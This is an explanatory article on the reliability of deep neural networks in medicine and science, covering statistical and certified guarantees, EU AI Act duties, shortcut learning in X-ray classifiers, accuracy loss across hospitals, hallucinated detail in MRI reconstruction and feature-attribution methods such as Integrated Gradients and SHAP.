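# The Reliability of Deep Neural Networks: What Explanations Show and What Computation Can Guarantee

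## Neural network classifiers and the kinds of guarantee one can ask for

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets from examples. Given a photograph of a skin lesion or a set of laboratory values, it returns a number, an image or a category. Researchers use these networks in medical diagnosis, in reconstructing images from scanner data and in molecular simulation. Their average performance is often very good, but reliability concerns what anyone can guarantee about the answer for a single input, such as one patient's scan, and on what grounds. Much of the debate is about classifiers, which assign each input one of finitely many classes, such as "benign" or "malignant".

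### How a network turns an input into a class

The building block is the artificial neuron, which McCulloch and Pitts introduced in 1943 as a simplified model of a nerve cell. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a function of n input numbers:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b)

The numbers w are the weights, b is the bias, and ρ is a fixed activation function. The most common choice by far is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ρ(t) = max{0, t}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a row of neurons with the same inputs. In a layered network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer usually omits the activation. A deep network has many layers.

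Weighted sums and the ReLU are continuous functions, so the raw output of a network built from them changes without jumps as the input changes. Classes such as "benign" and "malignant" are discrete, so the network needs a final rule to turn its output into a class, either by taking the class with the largest score or by comparing a single score with a threshold. A classifying network therefore consists of a continuous part, the feature map, followed by a discontinuous classification step.

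Redesigning the classifier cannot remove the jump. If one can move continuously between any two inputs without leaving the set of possible inputs, then any continuous function from that set to a finite list of classes is constant. A classifier that gives two different answers must therefore jump somewhere. Later theorems about computable functions (roughly, those whose values a digital computer can approximate to any desired accuracy) depend on this fact.

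A toy network small enough to work by hand has both parts. Suppose a dermatologist records two numbers for a mole, its diameter x₁ and its darkness x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network has two neurons in the middle and one output score z, with constants invented for the purpose:

h₁ = max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1}

h₂ = max{0, x₂ − x₁}

z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

If z is above zero, the class is "refer"; otherwise it is "send home". A mole with diameter 0.6 and darkness 0.7 has h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.1, so z = 0.2 and the class is "refer". At the same diameter, a darkness of 0.64 gives z = 0.02, which is still "refer", but 0.63 gives z = −0.01, which is "send home". This 0.01 difference in darkness changes the features only slightly and z by 0.03, but it changes the patient's care.

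Practitioners determine a real network's constants by training it on examples with known answers. They first set some examples aside for testing and choose an architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each). Training minimises a loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs on the remaining examples lie from the known answers. The basic version in Kutyniok's survey is the mean squared difference, (1/m) Σ (Φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where Φ is the network and yᵢ the known answer for example xᵢ. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With large data sets, practitioners estimate the direction from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

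Suppose the mole with darkness 0.63 turned out to be malignant, and the target score for malignant moles is +1. Its loss is (−0.01 − 1)², about 1.02. One gradient step of size 0.1, applied only to the final constant, lowers that constant from 0.5 to 0.298. The score rises to 0.192, the loss falls to about 0.65, and the output becomes "refer". Training moves the jump in the output without removing it, and every other mole that used to score between −0.202 and zero now also gets "refer", whether or not it is malignant.

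### Test accuracy, distribution shift and stability

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the network classifies correctly. These examples must be kept out of training, since otherwise the figure would partly measure memorization. Even when they are, test accuracy is an average over one particular set of examples.

Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied those cases and the population on which people later use the network. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera that records every mole 0.1 paler. The first mole above, with darkness 0.7, now enters the network as 0.6. Its score drops from 0.2 to −0.1, and the patient goes home. The mole hasn't changed, and the accuracy figure is still correct for the old camera.

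A function is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. The toy feature map is stable because the score moves by at most 4δ if neither measurement moves by more than δ. The classifier as a whole is not stable at the boundary between the classes, where an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch the answer. A stable function can still give wrong answers. For example, a function that sends everybody home is stable because its output never changes.

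An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to flip the class. For the first mole, lowering both measurements by 0.05 brings the score to exactly zero, which is enough to change the class. Images are much more vulnerable because they have so many inputs. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels and its score has a slope of only 0.001 in each. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction moves the score by 0.5, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change. Kutyniok gives the example of a traffic sign with a few stickers on it, which can lead an autonomous vehicle to an entirely wrong decision.

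### Five kinds of guarantee

A patient with a mole might reasonably ask how far to trust the network's classification of it. Several answers are possible, and we can rank them roughly by how much she would learn from them about her own case.

The weakest guarantee is measured accuracy on a test set. For example, a network may have classified 950 of 1,000 test moles correctly, but that result covers only those moles, not a new one.

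A statistical bound extends the figure to a population. If the test cases are independent random draws from that population, and nobody used them to tune the network, Hoeffding's inequality implies with confidence 1 − δ that the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of test cases. At 95 percent confidence, the subtraction is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 for 10,000. The dermatologist could now promise that the network is right at least 91 percent of the time among people like those in the sample, and add that the method behind this figure gives too high a bound at most one time in twenty. More data narrows the margin, but the bound still describes the population rather than an individual patient. The network could have an overall accuracy of 95 percent and still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2 percent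 of patients, and any given patient may belong to that group. After a distribution shift, the bound no longer applies because the test cases are not random draws from the new population.

A proof that covers a region of inputs applies to the individual patient. In the toy network, consider the region of all moles whose diameter is within 0.04 of 0.6 and whose darkness is within 0.04 of 0.7. The score can fall by at most 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 from its value of 0.2, so it stays above zero and the class is "refer" throughout the region. Proving such a property of a trained network is called certification. Here it shows that measurement errors of up to 0.04 could not have changed the patient's result. The result may still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the whole region. The ranking is therefore loose here, since the statistical bound concerns how often the network is correct on average,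 while this sort of proof usually concerns whether its output stays the same for nearby inputs.

A still stronger guarantee bounds the error for every admissible input, with a proof that the output lies within a stated number ε of the truth. This makes most sense for quantities, such as a tumour volume reported to within two millilitres of the real one for anyone scanned. For classes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an error bound below 1 means that the classifier is never wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the input determines the answer. If two patients have identical images but different diseases, no function of the image can be right about both.

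The last kind of guarantee is a reliable warning whenever the answer is wrong. The network may err, but each time it does, a flag goes up and a doctor takes over, so the patient can rely on every unflagged answer. This would be easier to achieve than perfection if the system could flag every answer, but then the flag would be useless, so we must also require that it not flag correct answers. With two classes, such an exact warning is at least as hard to achieve as perfect classification, because reversing the flagged answers would make every answer correct. Warnings that sometimes flag correct answers are easier to build and can still be useful.

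### How Kutyniok divides the problem

In a later article, Kutyniok, in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* (2025), sorts the mathematical work on reliability into five directions. The first three correspond to three sources of error. Her 2022 survey compares a trained network with the true function by the average squared difference over all inputs, the "risk", and splits it as follows:

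risk ≤ optimization error + generalization error + approximation error

Expressivity deals with the approximation error, the error that remains even for the best network of a given architecture. The classical result is the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as one likes. The theorem covers feature maps but not the final step that picks a class, because that step is not continuous. Learning deals with the optimization error, the gap between the weights that training finds and the best ones for the training data. The loss has many local minima and saddle points, so gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the best weights, though in practice it tends to find good ones. Generalization deals with the gap between the loss on the training data and the risk over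 all inputs.

All three terms bound an average. With a risk of 0.01, the output can still be off by a full unit on 1% of inputs, so even successfully bounding all three terms would not guarantee an accurate output for an individual patient.

The fourth direction, explainability, is the attempt to determine which aspects of the input led an existing network to its decision, often without access to the network's training data. Kutyniok adds that if an explanation is to satisfy a legal requirement, the explanation method must also be reliable, which she thinks people often ignore. The fifth direction is the study of fundamental limits, and she thinks too few people pursue it. Digital hardware is discrete, while many problems in science are continuous, and for some of these problems no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy.

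### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Kutyniok wants legal terms such as the "right to explanation" to be stated mathematically, so that companies can't interpret them to suit themselves. She mainly has in mind the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one counts as high-risk if an independent "notified body" must assess it before sale. This covers all devices of class IIa and above, but not software that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption.

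According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The robustness paragraph covers errors and faults in the system or its environment. A separate paragraph on attacks by third parties covers adversarial examples, although accidental and malicious disturbances may cause errors through the same mathematical instability. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also disclose foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy, which seem to include distribution shift.

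In the ranking above, this is mostly a demand for measured accuracy and an honest account of where the measurement may stop holding. Neither article requires a proof about a region of inputs or a warning on every wrong answer, and neither sets a number for what counts as "appropriate". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and only one finished standard, on quality management.

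The duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed them. Articles 13 and 15 will apply to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

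The right to explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the AI system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only Annex III systems, so it excludes AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. It is unclear how much the right can do before December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

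Medical devices may become exempt from the accuracy and transparency duties. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the reform of the device rules that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would keep AI devices within the Act but free them from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could still add specific rules later. The Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026.

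## How accurate networks fail in medicine and science

The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy figures. A network with a high, correctly reported figure can still fail patients. It may have learned to recognise something other than the disease, or it may become less accurate when another hospital uses it. A network that reconstructs scans can also add anatomy that isn't there or omit a real lesion, with little effect on its score.

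Studies of medical classifiers usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same when the threshold between "healthy" and "ill" changes. A network with an excellent AUC can therefore misclassify many patients if the threshold is wrong for them.

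### Shortcuts

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the disease perfectly in their data. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the network is meant to detect.

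DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind to see what a network would learn from it. They took the negatives from 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital and the positives from 408 images that others had gathered from journal figures and websites. Their network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. They then trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, and tested on the first set, but the gap remained. Simpler models showed the same gap. The original model also showed it when the team counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

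Heatmaps had highlighted the side markers as important to the network's decisions, so the team tested their influence by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and cut them roughly 280-fold for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up into the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

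Some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. In both data sets, the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patient positioning differed between positives and negatives. A network may therefore pass an external test partly by using the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. The half that vanished supports most of this conclusion, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half also came from shortcuts, so "minority" is a plausible estimate. They also found that image-generating networks trained on the same data altered the lungs as well as the markers, so the data did contain real signs of disease that a network could learn.

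More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 data sets with networks built to react to a single image property, such as sharpness. It reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open data set from computer scientists, but not in three sets that medical professionals had put together. Those three sets could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning.

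One disease can also serve as a shortcut for another. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a network trained on many diseases together may raise its score for all of them when it detects one. To test this, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray without changing the rest of the anatomy. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93 percent of them realistic. For the six findings that the team kept, the requested disease was visible in 89 to 99 percent of cases.

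The team then added one disease at a time to healthy X-rays and gave the altered images to four existing networks. All four changed their predictions for diseases the team had not added. Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Part of that movement may be correct, because the editing tool often enlarged the heart when adding other diseases, and a network should report an enlarged heart if the image shows one. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 percent of the images edited for most other diseases, and in 92 percent of those edited for fluid in the lungs. The hernia score is better evidence of error, because it also moved when the team added fluid to the lungs, which has no medical connection with hernia.

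Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on both real and edited images. Its AUC on held-out images from the same source was 0.90 for fluid in the lungs and 0.92 for hernia, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for a network trained on the same real images alone. The gains on outside data were mostly smaller, and the AUC for lung masses fell slightly in two of the outside sets. Training on the edited images also introduced a new fault. Because each edited image had only one added disease, the network learned that diseases exclude each other and tended to score a second one too low.

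Hiding the relevant part of the image is a cruder test, but it needs no image generator. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish data set. They trained and tested one version on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out. Its AUC was at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray's direction reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting more information than that from the edges of the image. Networks trained on complete X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

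The team also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read some of the masked images. Among 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. This was one reader and a small sample, but the resident's low score makes it hard to argue that ordinary medical signs remained around the edges. The size of the black rectangle may explain part of the result, because it still shows how large the lungs were, and lung size can change with disease.

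The same group's work on eye photographs suggests that networks do use the size of a mask. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The network's AUC dropped to 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden and was 0.78 with only the disc visible, as expected if the network relied on the correct region. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region in only one class of images, the AUC jumped to 1.0. The network was using disc size, which alone does not indicate glaucoma, and a test that only hides regions would have missed this.

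Automatic detectors for shortcuts give conflicting results. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran twelve of them on artificial data. Three always reported a shortcut in data that had none. Four never reported one, however strong it was, because they need information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Requiring seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed weak shortcuts.

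### Losing accuracy in a new hospital

Shortcuts are one reason why accuracy drops elsewhere, but a network can also lose accuracy because the patients, the machines or the way doctors record diagnoses are different. The size of the loss depends heavily on the disease. Cooke and colleagues tested a network trained only on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on three other collections, with these AUCs:

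| Finding | NIH (training source) | PadChest | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Hernia | 0.82 | 0.78 | not recorded | 0.66 |

The network detects pleural effusion nearly as well in the other collections as in the NIH collection. Its performance on pneumonia is close to chance in two of the collections, while on lung masses it does slightly better in the Spanish collection than in the NIH one. No one could have predicted this pattern from the NIH column alone. The NIH figures are probably somewhat too high, since the network may have trained on some of the test images. The labels may also account for some of the loss in performance, because the collections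 take most of their diagnoses from written reports, and radiologists often disagree about pneumonia and fluid in the lungs.

Sourget and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, training networks on the Spanish X-rays and testing them on 22,004 NIH images. Networks trained on complete images had AUCs of 0.85 or more for pleural effusion in Spain. On the American images, they scored 0.72 for pleural effusion and between 0.56 and 0.72 for the other four conditions. Networks trained only on the lungs mostly did worse, with 0.53 for pleural effusion, even though they had fewer shortcuts to learn. Removing the surroundings also removes useful context, and it does not remove differences between scanners, which affect the lungs too.

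A test can also give misleading results without any change of hospital if information about the test cases leaks into training. In *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise 15 conditions from 20,351 photographs of the back of the eye. They first divided the photographs at random into training and test sets, and the AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 or higher across the conditions. But many patients had several photographs, and some patients had photographs in both sets, so the network could recognise an eye it had already seen and repeat the diagnosis.

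The team estimated the effect by matching blood vessel patterns, which are unique to each eye, and keeping all photographs of one patient together. The average AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, fell from 0.931 to 0.623 when averaged over the conditions. The problem was much clearer in the F1 score because F1 depends on the threshold and, averaged this way, gives rare diseases the same weight as common ones.

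In an eye clinic, the network got 44 of 68 cases right, or 64.7 percent. Calling everyone healthy would have been right in 35 cases, or 51 percent. The network found all six cases of glaucoma and diabetic eye disease, but it also flagged 15 of the 35 healthy people. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be from 53 to 76 percent.

The clinic's result of 64.7 percent can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.97, because the two numbers measure different things. Vasilev and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the patient mix, since healthy people made up half of the clinic's cases but only a fifth of the test set. They estimate that this lowered the result by 8 to 12 percentage points, but reweighting the clinic's results to the test set's mix gives about 69 percent, a difference closer to five points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the clinic used the same cameras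 as the training data. The study is therefore good evidence of leakage, but much weaker evidence of how a network performs at a new site.

### Invented and missing detail in reconstructed scans

In the failures described so far, the network misclassified a correct image. Other networks produce the images doctors use for diagnosis. An MRI scanner measures the frequencies that make up an image, one line at a time, and a computer turns the lines into a picture. Each line takes time, so hospitals would like to measure fewer. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner measures about a quarter of the lines, and the reconstruction method estimates the rest. A network does this based on what its training images looked like.

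Some loss of detail is unavoidable. If x is the true image and A is the measurement, the scanner produces the data y = Ax. Suppose a lesion r leaves no trace in the data, so that Ar = 0. Then A(x + r) = Ax, which means the data are the same with and without the lesion, and any method must return the same picture for both. For example, a scanner that recorded only the sum of two pixels could not tell 3 and 5 from 5 and 3. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes how to construct realistic details that leave almost no trace in the data. The researchers added such details to brain scans, and the reconstruction network removed them as if they were noise.

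A network can also lose details that do leave a trace in the measurements. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT in three ways. First, an algorithm searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible, making ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while keeping ‖r‖ small, where f is the network. Second, the researchers added small but clearly visible objects, such as card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to see whether they survived reconstruction. Third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the image.

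Every network failed at least one of the first two tests. Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, preserved the letters perfectly, but almost invisible changes filled its images with artefacts, some of which a doctor could have mistaken for anatomy. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on ellipses, lost the letters altogether. Three of the networks produced worse images when given more data. As a control, the researchers ran compressed sensing, an older family of methods with mathematical stability guarantees, on the same inputs. It handled them well, so the measurements contained the necessary information and the failures were due to the networks. Some instability is unavoidable in a classifier, because its output must jump from one label to another somewhere. These reconstruction problems had a stable solution, and later theorems on training help explain why the networks did not find it.

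Searching for a worst-case change does not show how often such changes occur. In the earlier example of an image with 50,000 pixels, small shifts that all went in the unfavourable direction moved the score by 0.5. If the direction is random for each pixel, shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.002. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large statistical tests might show the harmful cases to be rare, but they add that each network would need its own tests.

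#### The fastMRI challenges

Two public competitions tested image reconstruction on ordinary scans, without any adversarial search. The organisers took complete MRI data, deleted most of the lines, and asked teams to reconstruct the images. They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for a perfect copy, and then sent the best entries to radiologists.

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll et al., 2020) reports on the competition's 2019 round, which used knee scans. At fourfold acceleration, none of the top four reconstructions of one knee showed a subtle bony growth beneath the cartilage. At eightfold acceleration, the top entries did not show a tear in a meniscus. The organisers note that any reconstruction method might have lost such faint detail at that acceleration. A metal implant did not harm any of the images,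 although people had feared that such unusual features would cause networks to make errors.

In 2020 the organisers moved to brain scans and asked six radiologists how well each image showed the disease. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that one network added a blood vessel that was not there, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a false fold to the surface of the brain. In some cases a network made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which is worse for the patient because nothing in the image then looks suspicious.

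These images had high SSIM scores. Mai (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calls this a "metric blind spot". The score averages over millions of volume elements, so a lesion of a few cubic millimetres hardly affects it. In a scan with two million elements of one cubic millimetre each, a lesion of 8 cubic millimetres makes up 0.0004 percent of the total. Clinically irrelevant differences, however, can change the score a lot. One team in the 2020 challenge set the air around the head to almost zero, and this lowered its SSIM score by about 0.3.

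However, the radiologists preferred the finalist with the highest SSIM in 16 of the 18 cases they judged. Researchers can use SSIM to tell a better method from a worse one, but not to check whether the image of a particular brain contains an invented vessel.

The challenge also tested a change of equipment. Teams trained their networks on data from Siemens scanners, then had to reconstruct images from GE and Philips data. Most did reasonably well on Philips data, but many struggled with GE, largely because GE scanners discard some of the raw data before saving the file. Muckley and colleagues had seen this difference alone lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 when nobody adjusted for it. Several radiologists said they would not accept any images from this track or the eightfold one. Results were better for fourfold acceleration on familiar scanners, where the radiologists sometimes saw no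 important difference between the best entries. An earlier study had also found a network's fourfold knee images interchangeable with normal ones for diagnosis.

#### Can reconstruction be stabilised?

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) responded to Antun's group in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* with a method called ACID, which repeatedly corrects the network's first image. ACID cleans up the image with compressed sensing, calculates what the scanner would have measured if the image were right, and compares this with the real measurements. The network then reconstructs an image from the difference, and ACID adds it as a correction. The cycle repeats until little difference remains. When the team applied ACID to two of the networks that had failed, Ell 50 and DAGAN, the three instabilities disappeared. In their examples, the letters were legible again and the images were better than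 those from compressed sensing alone.

The main assumption in their argument for why this works is that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is meant to reconstruct. If the error is at most half as large, each round at least halves the remaining visible error, so at most about 3 percent remains after five rounds. The team did not prove that their network meets this assumption. The correction also works only on errors that leave a trace in the measurements, and for other errors ACID depends on the network having learned well.

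So networks are not inevitably unstable, but newer ones still can be. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an attack on recent networks that build the physics of the scanner into their design. Imperceptible changes to the input still made them invent or delete features. The paper concludes that such errors could easily arise from noise alone, but a search for worst cases cannot establish that.

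*Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) counted how often methods that turn thick-slice brain scans into finer ones invent or erase lesions in ordinary use. It used scans of 29 people with 2,597 lesions that experts had marked by hand. The methods invented few lesions of any size. Their main failure was erasing real ones, mostly the smallest. The learned methods erased fewer small lesions than plain interpolation did, although one of them invented more. This supports the 2019 organisers' suspicion that networks are not especially to blame for missing detail. The results also suggest that invented lesions may be less common than erased ones.

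Detecting such errors has also become easier. In 2020 the fastMRI organisers knew of no automatic way to measure invented detail. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents an automatic method that marks suspicious patches. On accelerated MRI, it marked almost entirely the same areas as an earlier method. The method is meant to find false structures that matter for a given task, and its developers do not expect it to catch every error.

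### What measured performance can settle

A network can still be useful without a worst-case guarantee. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored the mammograms first, and most of those with low scores went to a single radiologist. Screening with AI found more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by over 40 percent. The AI group also had no more cancers diagnosed between screenings than the other group.

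A trial like this avoids several of the problems above. It compares what happened to the women, so its conclusion holds whether or not the network uses shortcuts. Nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards or worry about leaked test cases. But it evaluates a network together with radiologists, on particular machines and in a particular population, so a hospital elsewhere would still have to check that the result holds there.

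Within days of a hurricane forecast, the storm's actual path is known. Forecasters can therefore score an AI model on every storm, alongside the older physical models, and notice quickly if it gets worse. Hospitals seldom get such prompt feedback. A lesion missing from a scan may be discovered years later, or nobody may ever connect it with the scan.

An average can also hide how consistent a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure was how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, these five models averaged 86 percent. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude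 Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Errors compound in this way, but less than independent errors would. If each answer had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra's average, all 16 answers to a question would be right only 70 percent of the time. The actual figure was 92.4 percent, because the model's errors were concentrated on the same few questions. A user who asks one of those questions again will probably get another wrong answer.

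These figures don't transfer directly to medical networks. The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. People make mistakes on these questions too. A single person answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured how consistent people are. An ordinary image classifier also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image, so testing it repeatedly on one image would reveal nothing. The results for close variants are relevant, though, because two scans of one patient taken a minute apart are variants of this kind. An accuracy figure based on one scan per patient doesn't show whether the network would give the same answer for both.

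Rare failures are harder still to rule out by testing. If a network makes no serious error in n randomly chosen cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. The fastMRI radiologists judged 18 cases in 2020. Even if those had been a random sample and every image had been flawless, the network could still have made serious errors in 15 percent of scans. To show with the same confidence that a network invents a lesion in fewer than one scan in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 scans in a row with no invented lesions, each checked against a complete reference scan. The hospital would have to repeat the test if the manufacturer retrained the network.

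## What relevance scores for input features can and cannot show

Few hospitals can check 30,000 scans against complete references. An easier way to look for problems is to examine which parts of the input produced a single decision. An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a laboratory value, a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. For images, software usually displays the scores as colours laid over the picture, called a heatmap or saliency map.

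Suppose the heatmap for a photograph of a mole highlights a dark patch near its edge. A dermatologist might conclude that the network used the patch, meaning that its output depends on those pixels. She might also conclude that the output would change if the patch were paler, or that the patch is a sign of cancer. None of these claims follows from the others. A network can use a feature that makes no difference to its answer for a particular patient, because something else in the image would have led to the same answer. It can also use a medically irrelevant feature, as the COVID-19 networks did with the side markers on X-rays. Calculations on the network alone cannot establish whether the patch is a sign of cancer, because that depends on facts about skin.

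Researchers call an attribution faithful if it describes what the network does, and plausible if it matches what an expert would point to. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a heatmap can have either property without the other.

### Four common methods

The simplest relevance score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when feature xᵢ changes and the other features stay fixed. In the toy network for moles, the first patient's mole had a diameter of 0.6 and a darkness of 0.7. At these values, the gradient is 1 for diameter and 3 for darkness, so lowering the darkness by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.03.

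A gradient measures only how the output changes very close to the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve has flattened and the gradient is only 0.034. A user who looked at the gradient alone would think x hardly mattered. Researchers call this problem saturation.

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with saturation by adding up the gradient along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and ends at the actual input x:

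IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example, this gives the full 0.993. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. For the mole, we can use a diameter and darkness of zero, which in effect means no mole. Along the line from this baseline to the patient's values, the gradient for diameter is −1 for the first 77 percent and +1 for the rest, so diameter gets a score of −0.32. Darkness gets a score of 1.02.

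SHAP, also from 2017, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The features join one at a time in random order, and each gets the average change in output at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. With the same baseline as before, diameter gets a SHAP value of 0 and darkness gets 0.7. Diameter gets 0 because the score stays at −0.5 if it joins first and at 0.2 if it joins second.

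To compute v(S), someone has to decide how to handle absent features. The software can set them to baseline values or average over values from other patients, using either all of those values or only the ones consistent with the features present. These choices can produce different SHAP values. An exact calculation for d features also needs up to 2^d values of v, so with more than about 20 features the software generally has to estimate the result from a sample of them.

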